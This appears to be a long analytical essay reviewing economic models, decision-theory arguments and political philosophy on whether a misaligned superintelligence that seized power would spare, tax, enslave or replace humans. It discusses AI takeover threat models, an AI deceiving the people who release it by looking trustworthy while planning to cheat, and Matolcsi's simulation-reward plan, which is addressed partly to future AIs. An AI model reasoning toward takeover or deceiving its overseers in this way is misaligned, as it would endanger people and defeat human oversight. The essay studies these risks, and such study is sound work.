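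Researchers disagree about how much the conquerors were to blame for the decline of Indigenous populations in the Americas. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts two explanations. The more widely accepted one is that Indigenous people were especially susceptible to the new diseases. The other is that disease was only one cause, along with war, killings, falling birth rates and the breakdown of infrastructure.

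The Spanish conquest in the sixteenth century shows that a takeover can kill most of a population even if the conquerors would rather have kept it alive as a workforce. But the Spaniards did not know what caused smallpox and could not have stopped it. A superintelligent AI would understand the side effects of its actions and could prevent many of them. If billions died anyway, it would probably be because the AI had not cared enough to save them. The AI could also spread a disease on purpose.

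In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, Brennan-Marquez finds a more hopeful precedent in animals. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart, and humans ignore most plankton. Brennan-Marquez argues that greater capability would make it easier for an AI to wipe people out, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them, so capability alone does not make catastrophe more likely.

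But an AI that avoids people has to leave them their land and sunlight. Humans don't want to live in the open sea, which is partly why they leave jellyfish alone. Animals that live where humans want to farm have often done much worse.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* estimates how often a newly capable species drives others to extinction. The cases include large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and island birds wiped out by invading mammals. The estimates range from 0% to 67% of species, with a weighted average of about 6.7%. Freitas-Groff warns that humans may be very different from a superhuman AI, and that AI might cause extinctions in other ways.

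Counting species also misses most of the killing. Hunters and settlers reduced the American bison from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand in the nineteenth century, but such a count would record the bison as a surviving species.

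## What could a ruler that nobody can resist gain by sparing people?

The settlers who destroyed the bison filled the same plains with cattle, which they fed and guarded because the cattle made them money. A ruler that neither cares about people nor fears them might also keep them alive for profit. It could take part of what they produce, or someone else might pay it to leave them alone.

### Taxing instead of plundering

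In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) imagines a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. It needs zinc, which people mine, and nobody can punish or escape it. If it seized all their zinc, people would expect to lose everything again and have little reason to keep mining. The AI might therefore do better by taking only part of the zinc each year and leaving people enough to make the work worthwhile.

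Suppose the ruler gets *S* from plundering people in the first year and *s* in each later year, when they have mostly given up. A steady tax brings in *T* every year. The ruler has a discount factor δ, so it values zinc next year at δ times the same zinc now. Taxing people forever is then worth

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − δ)

and plundering them is worth

*S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good as plundering when

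δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, taxing yields at least as much as plundering if the discount factor is at least 4/8, or 0.5. A ruler with a factor of 0.9 gets 60 from taxing and only 28 from plundering. A ruler with a factor of 0.3 gets about 8.6 from taxing and 10.9 from plundering, so it takes everything at once.

A ruler that values next year at less than half of this year is very impatient. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be much more patient, because it can keep backup copies of itself and need not die. Some researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, since they would have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that such an AI would be more likely to plunder if it did gain power.

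The ruler might even limit its own power to tax. If it usually takes 60% of what people mine, and they mine 10 tonnes a year, it gets 6 tonnes. If a firm promise to take no more than 40% encouraged people to mine 20 tonnes, it would get 8. Kings have sometimes accepted such limits so that their subjects would invest more. Nobody could force the ruler to keep its promise, but if it didn't, people would mine less the following year.

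Thompson's reasoning also applies to an AI that enslaves people. Such an AI would feed, treat and educate its slaves if this increased what they produced over their lifetimes. But an owner's interest in output protects slaves only if replacing them costs more than keeping them alive. On Caribbean sugar plantations, deaths outnumbered births for generations, and the owners made up the difference by buying more people from Africa.

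An AI might find it easiest to replace people with machines. In Thompson's model, *s* is what the ruler can take from discouraged people after it has plundered them. Suppose instead that the ruler cleared people off the land and put machines there that brought in 8 a year from the second year onwards. Taxing people would then be better only if the discount factor were at least 4/2, or 2, and it can't be more than 1. A more patient ruler would now have more reason to replace people. With a factor of 0.9, taxing them is still worth 60, but replacing them is worth 82.

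### Rivals and credit

In another of Thompson's cases, several equally strong AIs each control a territory. People whom one AI plunders can move to another's territory and take some of their mining capacity with them, so each AI has reason to take less than it could. The condition is the same as before, except that *s* is now what the AI can still take after people have left.

A world-governing AI has no rivals, so this protection would end once one AI had won. Even before then, competition would protect people only while at least one AI wanted what they produce. If none did, people could leave one territory and find that no other AI would let them in.

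In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has no long-term stake in people and only one chance to take their zinc. But it cannot steal zinc that they have not yet mined. If people mine only enough for themselves, an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Suppose a delivery of zinc is worth 5 to the AI, and ignoring people and doing something else is worth 3. The AI will pay in advance if it values a later delivery at least 60% as much as an immediate one. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

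This defence works better against a thief, who can only take what is already there, than against a ruler, who can order people to dig and punish those who refuse. Thompson also assumes that an AI that does not want to trade will leave people alone, but it might not if it wanted the ground they were living on.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. People might pay it to pollute less, and the worse the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay, but desperation would not give them anything the AI wanted.

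### Comparative advantage

In a footnote, Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want people's zinc even though it could mine zinc better itself. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose one of the ruler's machines can do 100 units of research in an hour or sort 50 tonnes of scrap metal. In the same time, a person can do 1 unit of research or sort 2 tonnes. The machine is far better at both jobs. But if the person sorts 2 tonnes, the machine saves 2.4 minutes, in which it can do 4 units of research. The person gives up 1 unit of research, so total research rises by 3 units.

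This assumes that the ruler has a fixed number of machines. Suppose it could use the land, energy and materials that support one person to run a tenth of another machine. That tenth would do 10 units of research an hour, while the person saves the ruler only 4, so the ruler would do better without the person. It would gain by keeping them only if those resources could run less than a twenty-fifth of a machine. If the person works eight hours a day and the machine never stops, the limit falls to one seventy-fifth.

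The economics writer Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that most people could still have well-paid jobs if AI were better than them at everything, because the supply of AI would be limited. Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that Smith allows an exception if energy can be turned into more computing power, because starving people and building more AI could then be profitable. Something like this happened to America's working animals. Horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but most horses and mules disappeared once machines could do their work.

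Other economic models also suggest that people's comparative advantage may not be worth much. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the wages of people whom AI outclasses must be low enough for an employer to prefer hiring them to buying more computing power, and high enough for them to prefer the job to their alternatives. In one example, a fairly weak AI lowers specialists' wages by about 30% and coordinators' by about 46%, but nobody loses their job. If the most an employer would pay does not cover a worker's food, however, no wage can meet both limits.

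*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models trade between strong and weak agents. AIs more powerful than everyone else bring the others no economic benefit in any equilibrium of the model.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the human advantage "precarious" because AI keeps learning to do tasks that once required human judgement. It expects some human jobs to last longer, including checking the work of AIs, since mistakes can be expensive for whoever is liable, and deciding what AIs should aim for. An indifferent ruler would have little use for people in either job, because nobody could sue it over mistakes and it would already know what it wanted.

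The ruler does not enjoy human company as people do, so it would not gain that by sparing them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks people will always have an edge over AI because people care about other people. This is a good reason for a café to keep its human waiters, because its customers are people too.

### Mohseni's model

How long people's work would protect them depends on how much the ruler would lose without it. Mohseni has worked this out in a model where people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People get a share *x* of it, and their wellbeing is

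1 − e^(−*sx*)

Here *s* is how productive the resources are in human hands. (This is not the *s* in Thompson's model.) Before AI, people had all the resources, and *s* was 1. If AI makes resources *s* times as productive, people need only a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before. For example, if resources become ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them.

People also need a share, *m*, to keep working and to maintain the factories and institutions that the AI relies on. If they get less, the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it could otherwise make from its own resources. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. It is 0 if the AI can make nothing without people and 1 if it does not need them.

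An AI that takes everything for itself produces θ, as a fraction of the most it could make with people's help. If it leaves people a share *x* and they keep working, it produces 1 − *x*. An AI that does not care about people will therefore leave them less than 1 − θ. To be better off than before AI, they need more than 1/*s*, and they need at least *m* to keep working. Exchange can benefit both sides only if

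θ < 1 − max(*m*, 1/*s*)

Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and 5% to keep working. The limit is then 90%. If the AI could produce 80% as much without them, it would gain by leaving them any share up to 20%, which is more than the 10% they need. If it could produce 92% as much, it would still gain by giving them the 5% that keeps them working, but they would be worse off than before. If it could produce more than 95% as much, it would have no reason to keep them.

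The AI's overall capability makes no difference. An AI that makes 80 paperclips alone and 100 with people's help is in the same position as one that makes 80 billion alone and 100 billion with help. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AIs still depend on human labour, chips and power, as well as how capable they are.

The model assumes that AIs will need people less as they improve. This would happen if AIs learned to do all human work and robots took over the whole supply chain for computers. But new jobs that need people might keep appearing, and AIs could then continue to depend on people. That dependence seems unlikely to last under a superintelligence, which would have strong reasons to find a substitute for anything it could get only from people.

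The ruler may also need some people but not others. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until none is better off than it would be without a deal. A group gains from the AI's dependence only if the AI cannot get the same thing elsewhere. For example, the few people who know how to run the last human chip factory might do well until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else would have to rely on its goodwill much earlier.

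Competition among AIs would not solve this problem. If two AIs both wanted people's help, they would bid against each other, and people would get the full value of their help. But that value is still only 1 − θ, and it falls to zero when the AIs no longer need people.

### Insatiable goals

Once the AI is fully independent, only care can keep people as well off as they were before. Mohseni measures care by a number α between 0 and 1. The AI gives people's wellbeing a weight of α, and gives the output of its own project a weight of 1 − α. Each unit of resources produces κ units of that output, so κ measures the AI's capability. If the AI can dictate terms to people, they will be better off than before only if

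α > κ / (κ + *s*/e)

where e is about 2.72. If κ and *s* are both 10, α has to be above 0.73. If κ rises to 1,000 and *s* stays at 10, α has to be above 0.996. As the AI becomes more capable, the care it needs gets closer and closer to the maximum, because everything it leaves to people could have produced more and more of what it wants.

This result depends on the goal being insatiable. If the AI eventually had enough paperclips, it would lose less and less by leaving resources to people, and α would not have to approach 1. Nor would α have to approach 1 if people's resources became more productive as fast as the AI did. If *s* always equals κ, α only has to be above 0.73.

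Mohseni's result differs from the idea that a ruler would need to care only slightly to spare people, in large part because it measures care differently. Mohseni compares people's wellbeing with a fixed number of paperclips, so an AI that can make a hundred times as many paperclips cares relatively less about people at the same α. The weight *w* in *V* + *wS* measures care relative to the ruler's whole project, however big. On that scale, the ruler's capability cancels out, and *w* only has to be above e/*s*. That threshold is about 0.27 if *s* is 10, and about three billionths if people's needs are so small that *s* is a billion.

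So Mohseni gives good reason to worry about a ruler that would give up only a fixed number of paperclips for people, like the one that would give up one star but not two.

### Unequal partners

Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted a long time. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They have survived inside other cells for more than a billion years, although most of their genes have moved to their hosts. Farm animals have much less power than farmers, but there are billions of them.

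Mohseni replies that these relationships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. When the need ends, the weaker partner may disappear. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they once did. Farm animals are still useful, but farmers control how they live and breed.

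The economy might also grow so large that supporting people would take only a tiny part of it. Mohseni replies, much as Yudkowsky did about sunlight, that this would not give an indifferent AI a reason to support them. Mohseni also accepts Barnett's point that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them, but only if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything they have.

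### Contracts and laws

People might try to make trade with AIs last by giving AIs legal rights to own property and make contracts. Goldstein, who listed these rights among his remedies for war, defends the idea with the legal scholar Peter Salib in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. But according to Mohseni, Salib and Goldstein leave out of their argument the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

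Suppose an AI could gain 100 once by seizing everything people own, or 1 a year by trading with them. With a discount factor of δ, trading forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), so the AI will keep trading if δ is at least 0.99. If people become less useful and trade brings in only 0.1 a year, δ has to be at least 0.999. If they have nothing left to sell, the AI will stop trading however patient it is.

The economist Robin Hanson trusts law more than shared values. If everyone accepts the same laws, people can retire and live on the income from what they own, even when nobody wants their labour. Like Barnett's norm against robbing the obsolete, such laws could work among many AIs but would not restrain a single ruler.

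The ruler could still keep the law if doing so were one of its final aims. Mohseni counts this as a form of alignment, because people would then depend on the AI's values rather than on what it gained from them. He recommends building such commitments while people can still stop the development of more powerful AIs.

### Buyers from space

Even if people had nothing to offer, someone else might give the ruler something in return for sparing them. Redwood Research acknowledged this possibility in its estimate of how many people would die.

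In the simplest case, the ruler meets aliens as it spreads through space, and some of them want to buy humanity's freedom. Even a small chance of finding such a buyer could be enough reason to spare people. Suppose sparing them uses a billionth of the ruler's resources, and the ruler thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting aliens who would pay for their freedom. Sparing people is then worthwhile if those aliens would pay more than a millionth of what the ruler owns.

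But the ruler might not need living people to make the sale. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares thinks an AI might scan people's brains as it killed them and store the scans in case someone wanted them later. Storing scans would take far fewer resources than preserving the Earth, so even a very small chance of a sale might justify storing them. Friendly aliens could run the scans as software and give the people a small place to live. Aliens who did not think a copy was the same person might offer more for living people, but the ruler would have to guess this before it met them.

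Soares stresses that people would owe their rescue to the aliens' kindness, not to any bargain people had made. The aliens would also have to care about humans in particular. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes saw only a 5–10% chance that dealings with aliens would give an AI a reason to spare people. The commenter thought many kind aliens might be just as happy with a trillion contented beings of some other sort. But Redwood Research thinks only a tiny fraction of the beings with power would have to be willing to give the AI something in return for sparing people.

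Redwood Research mentions that a buyer could instead pay the ruler to harm people as a way of threatening others, and that the result could be worse than death. It considers this unlikely.

### Trade without contact

Some people think the ruler could also make deals with beings it will never meet. This is called acausal trade, because neither side can affect the other in the ordinary way. For example, suppose two identical computer programs are in separate rooms, and each has a button that takes $1 from itself and gives the other $10. They can't communicate, but because they are identical, they will make the same choice. If both press, each gains $9, so each has a selfish reason to press.

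A distant civilisation might make a similar deal with the ruler. It would predict which AIs spare their makers, then build paperclips for those AIs. The ruler would spare people because it expected someone to be making that prediction.

Soares accepts the general theory but thinks people expect too much of it. Agents who reason like this are not friendly to one another, and they cooperate only when their choice affects what the other side does. They would take advantage of a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would do the same thing whatever they chose.

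He argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that the people who release an AI would usually be like the rock. Suppose they have locked up an AI that wants paperclips, and they let it out because they think there is a 50% chance that it will leave them half of the universe. They expect to get a quarter on average. Once the AI has won, it reasons that they were only guessing, so they would have released it even if it was going to cheat. It therefore cheats, and gets twice as many paperclips as it would have by sharing.

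The AI would gain from being honest only if people understood it well enough to release it when it was going to keep its word and not otherwise. It would have reason to make itself easy to understand, but even more reason to look trustworthy while planning to cheat. Soares thinks that people who could tell an honest AI from a deceptive one could probably build an AI with good values instead, and would not need the deal.

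Asking for less would help people only a little. A single star system is a minute fraction of the universe, so the AI might leave one to people if there were even a tiny chance that they had seen through it. But the AI could still make a lot of paperclips from a star system, and Soares thinks a superintelligence could study the people who released it until it was practically certain that they had not known what to look for.

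Distant friends of humanity could use their resources to create happy lives where they already have control, instead of offering those resources to a paperclip-making AI in exchange for sparing the humans in its universe. Soares thinks they would mostly do good where it took the fewest resources. They might also recreate humans in their own territory, which would save copies of people but give the ruler no reason to spare the originals.

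### Paying the ruler from a simulation

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, humanity should use a small part of its wealth to run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. In some of them, a misaligned AI will take over. If it then commits to leaving the people on Earth alone for at least a billion years, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. Otherwise, it can expect at most a server to run on.

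Now suppose a misaligned AI takes over the real world. It cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations. If it is not, sparing people costs it one planet. If it is, sparing them earns it ten. With a probability *q* of being in a simulation, it does better by sparing people if

10*q* > 1 − *q*

which is true when *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi would give the AI less for each person it killed during the takeover. He would still give it two planets if it left only a small population alive and free, or if it killed everyone physically but ran them as conscious software.

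The AI may lose much more than one planet by sparing people, because protecting them could slow it down. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay would put about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of everything the AI could have reached. If aliens were expanding towards Earth, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as much as one part in a hundred million. An AI that saw a 10% chance of being in a simulation would then need at least nine times as much in return, or about a ten-millionth of everything humans owned in the worlds where they had succeeded. Matolcsi thinks enough people would give up that much to save their friends and families.

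Soares's earlier essay rejects several simpler plans of this kind. He argues that an AI could tell the real world from a simulation because the real world has far more computing power. Matolcsi replies that this is true of simulations people could run today, but not of those run by a civilisation that controls whole galaxies. Matolcsi's plan also requires the AI to commit itself before it is clever enough to check whether it is in a simulation.

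Soares also thinks a sensible AI would ignore threats, because giving in would encourage more of them. Matolcsi agrees that nobody should threaten the AI, and says he is offering a reward instead. Even an AI that refused to cooperate would get a server, and he wants every AI in the simulations to end up glad it exists.

It is harder to know what the simulators would want. They might reward an AI for being kind to people, but they might just as easily reward it for building gold obelisks or for pursuing its own goals well. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of people on Earth are the beings most likely to simulate this moment in Earth's history, and that many of them would want humans to survive. He published the plan partly so that a future AI could read it and see that some people meant to carry it out.

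But the people who meant to carry it out might change their minds. One commenter compared them to a child who promises to spend all the money he earns as an adult on comic books and action figures. Once humanity was safe, its descendants might see no point in giving planets to paperclip makers. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. And the AI would not need to be sure of getting the reward, as long as the reward was large enough.

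Another commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI could run simulations too. After wiping people out, it could simulate many young AIs and reward those that had ignored humanity's offer. Each young AI would then have reason to suspect that it was in one of these simulations instead. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would take up most of the resources, not the simulations. Some humans would give up many planets to save the Earth, but an AI that cared only about how many planets it had would not give up more than one to gain one, so it would find it hard to offer larger rewards than humans would.

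### Could humanity afford the payment?

Soares's main objection was about how much the survivors could offer. He relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps branching and different things happen in different branches. Someone's estimate of a 20% chance that humanity will build AI safely does not mean that humanity does so in 20% of the branches. It may do so in almost all of them or almost none, and the person may just not know which.

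If humanity fails in a branch where success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses, the branches where it succeeded would have only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. Soares reckoned that even if the people in those branches gave away everything they owned, they would struggle to buy a single star for those who had failed.

Matolcsi thought the outcome was far less settled. Over a few years, wars, elections and illnesses could change who builds AI and how carefully. If they made no noticeable difference, he argued, Soares's own work on AI safety would hardly matter either. He also thought the reward for sparing people could come from civilisations that separated from ours much earlier, perhaps 200 years ago.

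Soares agreed that the odds improve the further back one goes. But more distant survivors may care less about us in particular, and they would have more failed civilisations to rescue. He also thought they would waste most of their resources on simulating AIs unlike any real ones.

Soares withdrew that last argument after discussing it privately with Matolcsi. The survivors could, for example, watch for real species in their own region that were about to launch a misaligned AI, and make their offers to those AIs. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was one of those AIs should then accept the deal. Soares still thought the plan amounted to selling humanity to aliens. He expected the result to be strange rather than pleasant, because many of the buyers would be acting on whims, not repaying a debt.

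Soares and Matolcsi both think the number of simulations does not matter to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all possible worlds. More simulations would make it more confident that it was in one, but the simulators would have to divide what they give among more AIs. Such an AI would care about how much they would give in total and how likely humanity was to succeed. Matolcsi would still run many simulations, because the odds of being in one might impress a less calculating AI.

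An indifferent ruler could therefore have a selfish reason to spare people even if they were useless to it. But this depends on how the ruler thinks about simulations and distant strangers, and Matolcsi admits that an AI might not take such ideas seriously. The simulators might also find some AIs' goals too horrible to support with ten planets. And their offer would do little to prevent killing during a takeover, because an AI in a hurry would care more about winning than about losing a small part of its reward.

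This reason to spare people would also weaken over time. Simulating a large region of space would take enormous resources, so as the ruler spread through the galaxy and no simulators appeared, it would grow more confident that its world was real. Matolcsi therefore wants the AI to bind itself early. A ruler with fixed values could not give itself a new final aim of protecting people, but it might build a separate machine to guard the Earth, designed so that the ruler could never switch it off.

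## If there is no war, do people who disagree with the ruler fare well?

A ruler that spares people's lives may still leave them very little. Besides staying alive, most people want to live in their own way, pass on their customs and have some say in what happens to them.

### Three kinds of peace

A ruler with no rivals might leave a town of dissenters alone, letting people have the Earth and the sunlight that falls on it and keeping the rest of the solar system for itself. The townspeople would keep their homes, religion and local government, and might hardly notice that they had a ruler. But they would lose nearly everything beyond the Earth, including room to grow. If the Earth's population rose by 1% a year, it would be about a thousand times as large after 700 years, so at some point people would have to have fewer children. The ruler also wouldn't protect them from one another, even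 if their mayor became a tyrant.

A ruler that profited from people's work, like Thompson's zinc collector, would take more interest in them. It would tax the town's mine and keep the miners healthy enough to dig. People would keep part of what they produced and any customs that didn't reduce output, but they would probably lose the freedom to stop working. If they came to believe that mining was sinful, or wanted to spend half the year in prayer, the ruler would have no reason to let them stop work.

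A ruler that cared about people might give the town better food, housing and medicine than anyone has today (assuming it did not just alter people to make them easier to please). But the townspeople would lose the power to decide anything the ruler thought it could decide better. Suppose they love their old bridge, but the ruler calculates that a new one would save two lives and replaces it overnight. Nobody can vote the ruler out, take it to court or move to another country. They can complain, and the ruler may listen because it cares what they want, but it doesn't have to.

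The townspeople might be better off than before AI in all three cases. Whether that is enough depends partly on how much it is worth to live in peace only as long as someone else allows it. Philosophers have discussed this question for centuries under the heading of toleration.

### Permission and respect

Tolerating people means more than leaving them alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, you tolerate something only if you object to it, have reasons to put up with it anyway, and would stop putting up with it beyond some limit. A man who enjoys his neighbour's trumpet practice, or doesn't mind it, is not tolerating it. Similarly, a ruler that is indifferent to what people do is not tolerating them, even if it never interferes with them.

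Toleration also has to be voluntary. An AI that is still too weak to stamp out people's religions is only enduring them, unless it would also leave them alone if it had the power.

In *Between Domination and Justice*, the political philosopher Rainer Forst contrasts two conceptions of toleration. Under the permission conception, an authority lets a minority live by its own beliefs, within limits the authority alone sets. The minority accepts a lower status and relies on the authority for protection. Under the respect conception, citizens who disagree about how to live still regard one another as free and equal. They can still think their neighbours' way of life is wrong, but they accept that their common laws must be justified by reasons everyone can share.

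The two conceptions can lead to the same result. Some Europeans think Muslims may build mosques as long as they keep within limits set by the Christian majority, while others think a suitable place of worship is a basic right. Muslims might get their mosque either way, but if they have it only by permission, the majority can take it back without wronging them by its own standards. Forst takes Goethe's remark that "to tolerate means to insult" to be aimed at this kind of toleration.

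Groups of roughly equal power may also tolerate each other because they would rather not fight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the coexistence conception, and warns that if one group becomes stronger, it may see no reason to keep tolerating the other. A truce between people and an AI that was still gaining strength would have the same weakness.

It is hard to see how a ruler that nobody can stop could offer more than permission. Even if its final aim were to impose only laws that everyone could reasonably accept, and it consulted people constantly, it would still be the judge of what they could reasonably accept. If they disagreed with its judgment, the ruler would get its way, so even their equality would depend on its permission.

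### The Edict of Nantes

King Henry IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes in 1598, after 36 years of civil war between Catholics and Protestants. The edict, as translated in Macmillan's *Legislating Tolerance*, allowed Protestants to live anywhere in the kingdom without having to act against their consciences. They could also hold public office and attend the universities. But they could worship only in certain places, which did not include Paris, and they had to pay tithes to Catholic priests and close their shops on Catholic festivals.

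Henry declared the edict "perpetual and irrevocable". According to Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)*, a separate warrant gave the Protestants more solid protection by granting them 150 places of refuge, including 51 strongholds with their own garrisons. These places gave the Protestants some leverage until they lost them under Henry's son, Louis XIII. From then on, they depended entirely on the king's favour.

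Henry's grandson, Louis XIV, applied the edict more and more narrowly. From 1681, royal officials in several provinces lodged soldiers in Protestant homes to force the families to convert. In October 1685 Louis issued a new edict revoking Henry's. He ordered the demolition of Protestant churches and told priests to baptise Protestants' children as Catholics. According to the translation in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* (1995), he called the new edict "perpetual and irrevocable" as well.

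But Louis did not want to lose his Protestant subjects, so he forbade them to emigrate, threatening men with the galleys and women with prison. If they stayed and gave up worship, they could keep their property and carry on trading. In law, then, they were much like the taxed miners, who can earn a living but aren't free to follow their beliefs.

Even this promise was a ruse, as van der Linden (2022) explains in *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*. The secretary of war told an official in Normandy to lodge more soldiers with the most stubborn Protestants, so that they would stop thinking the promise protected them. By 1700 about 150,000 of France's 730,000 Protestants had escaped abroad.

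Louis went back on his grandfather's word, but this is not an argument for fixed values if, as several historians think, the monarchy's aim never changed. Henry had hoped that all his subjects would eventually worship in the same way, and Louis said he was completing his grandfather's plan. On this account, toleration was only a means of keeping the peace. Once Louis had made a truce with his foreign enemies in 1684, he no longer risked fighting them and the Protestants at the same time.

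Van der Linden warns that this makes the Revocation seem more inevitable than it was. He also stresses bitter memories of the civil wars, which both sides had passed down to later generations. But if toleration was even partly a means to other ends, the case shows how a ruler could withdraw it while keeping the same final aims. A world-governing AI could promise toleration while people still had leverage and break the promise once they lost it.

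French Protestants could at least flee abroad, where Protestant rulers took them in. Exiled pastors wrote sermons that sympathisers smuggled back to secret congregations in France. The monarchy did not last, and the revolutionaries restored freedom of worship in 1789. People under a world-governing AI could not count on being able to flee or overthrow their ruler.

### Kind masters

Suppose the ruler never withdraws its permission. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still call its subjects unfree. In *Republicanism* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes domination as a situation in which someone else can interfere in your life more or less at will, and with impunity. It does not matter whether they ever do. ("Republicanism" here means a tradition of thought about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome, not the American political party.)

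Pettit gave a Roman example in an interview with Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*. A slave has a master so gentle and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave can do almost anything he likes, but only because his master allows it.

Many philosophers have instead thought of freedom as non-interference: you are free as long as nobody actually gets in your way. On their view, Pettit's slave is fairly free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's later entry, also called *Republicanism*, points out that this view oddly implies that a slave becomes freer as he gets better at reading his master's moods and so staying on his good side.

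The same entry quotes Joseph Priestley, who wrote in 1769 that a British parliament able to take one penny from the American colonists could also take their last penny. Priestley thought the colonists were in servitude even though Britain governed them lightly. By the same reasoning, the town of dissenters would be in servitude even if the ruler had ignored it for a thousand years.

Pettit's account is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a world-governing AI safe just by giving it good values. Republicans like Pettit want the master to have less power, or people to depend on him less, rather than a better master.

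A well-meaning ruler could not easily fix this. Mounk mentions that the philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to renounce the rights English law gave him over his wife, but couldn't. He could only promise not to use them. A ruling AI could likewise promise not to interfere with people. To give up the power to interfere, it would have to create something capable of stopping it, and it would then no longer be a world-governing AI.

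Critics have replied that people really want security. If a kind ruler is certain never to hurt them, they have nothing to fear, and it is not obvious what they are missing. Pettit answers that they still have a master. This is a real loss to someone who wants to stand on equal terms with whoever governs them, but it may not outweigh everything else. A mother whose child is dying might reasonably prefer a kind master to a free republic if only the master had a cure.

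Freedom from domination isn't enough for a good life either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community in which fair and well-known rules govern every detail of life. Nobody there has arbitrary power over anyone else, but most people would not want to live in it.

### Do fixed values help?

A ruler with fixed values would be more predictable than a king, but predictability alone does not end domination. A slave who can predict his master's moods is still dominated by him. Whether fixed values could end domination depends on what makes power arbitrary, and republican theorists give two answers.

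Some think power is not arbitrary if effective rules known to everyone concerned reliably control it. A ruler with a fixed and public aim of never entering people's homes might pass this test, at least with respect to their homes. A ruler whose only aim was to satisfy people's wants would probably fail it, because nobody could predict how it would do so.

Others, including Pettit, think that the people subject to power must control it themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice. If she asks for them tonight, Bob can refuse, but he would be following her instructions. People who chose to put an AI in charge would lack Andrea's control if the AI had the final say, because they could not take back its power however much notice they gave. Their grandchildren would never have agreed to give it that power.

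Even so, permanent toleration would be worth a lot. If each new king has a one in ten chance of abolishing it, the chance that it survives ten kings is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An AI with toleration among its final aims is like one tolerant king who never dies or changes his mind. But an intolerant AI would be just as permanent, so people could not wait for a more tolerant successor.

The AI's developers would also have to get the aim right the first time. Suppose they wanted it to protect freedom of worship, and defined worship by listing every religion that existed at the time. A religion founded a century later would have no protection, and its followers could not persuade the AI to add it to the list. The AI could lift a ban based on a factual mistake, but it would not correct a mistake in its final aims, because by its own standards those aims would not be mistaken.

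### How bad is a small mistake?

Yudkowsky has argued that a small mistake in a ruler's values could make the whole future worthless if the ruler pursued those values to the extreme. This idea is called value fragility.

To explain how this could happen, Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral views to train lines around San Francisco. The Red and Green lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it does not matter which train you catch. After that, one goes to Richmond and the other to Warm Springs. Similarly, nearly all moral views agree in everyday life that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But a ruler that could rearrange whole galaxies would follow its moral view all the way to where it differs from others. It would fill the galaxies with bliss if it wanted as much happiness as possible, but leave them empty if it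 wanted only to minimise suffering.

How much people would lose depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten equally important parts, and the ruler provides nine in full but none of the tenth. People get 90% of the value of a good future if the values of the parts are added, but none of it if they are multiplied.

Yudkowsky's examples are of the second sort. One is a future in which everyone spends their life in a machine that gives them wonderful experiences but no contact with reality. Carlsmith mentions Katja Grace's reply that the examples are rather specific kinds of "slightly different". He adds that some of his friends hold values that would allow such a future, and he does not try to settle whether value is fragile.

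His friends raise an awkward question, because the argument isn't limited to AIs. If slightly different values lead to worthless futures, most people might find one another's ideal futures worthless too, unless they would come to agree after enough thought. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this isn't a convincing reason to expect such agreement. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can value both and still want to use them for very different things.

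### Lives or a share of the future?

Value fragility could be true without anyone dying. In Carlsmith's example, law-abiding paperclip makers use up most of the future but leave everyone else's backyards alone. A small mistake in the ruler's values threatens people's lives only if the ruler does not protect people and their land from its project, or if the mistake is in that protection.

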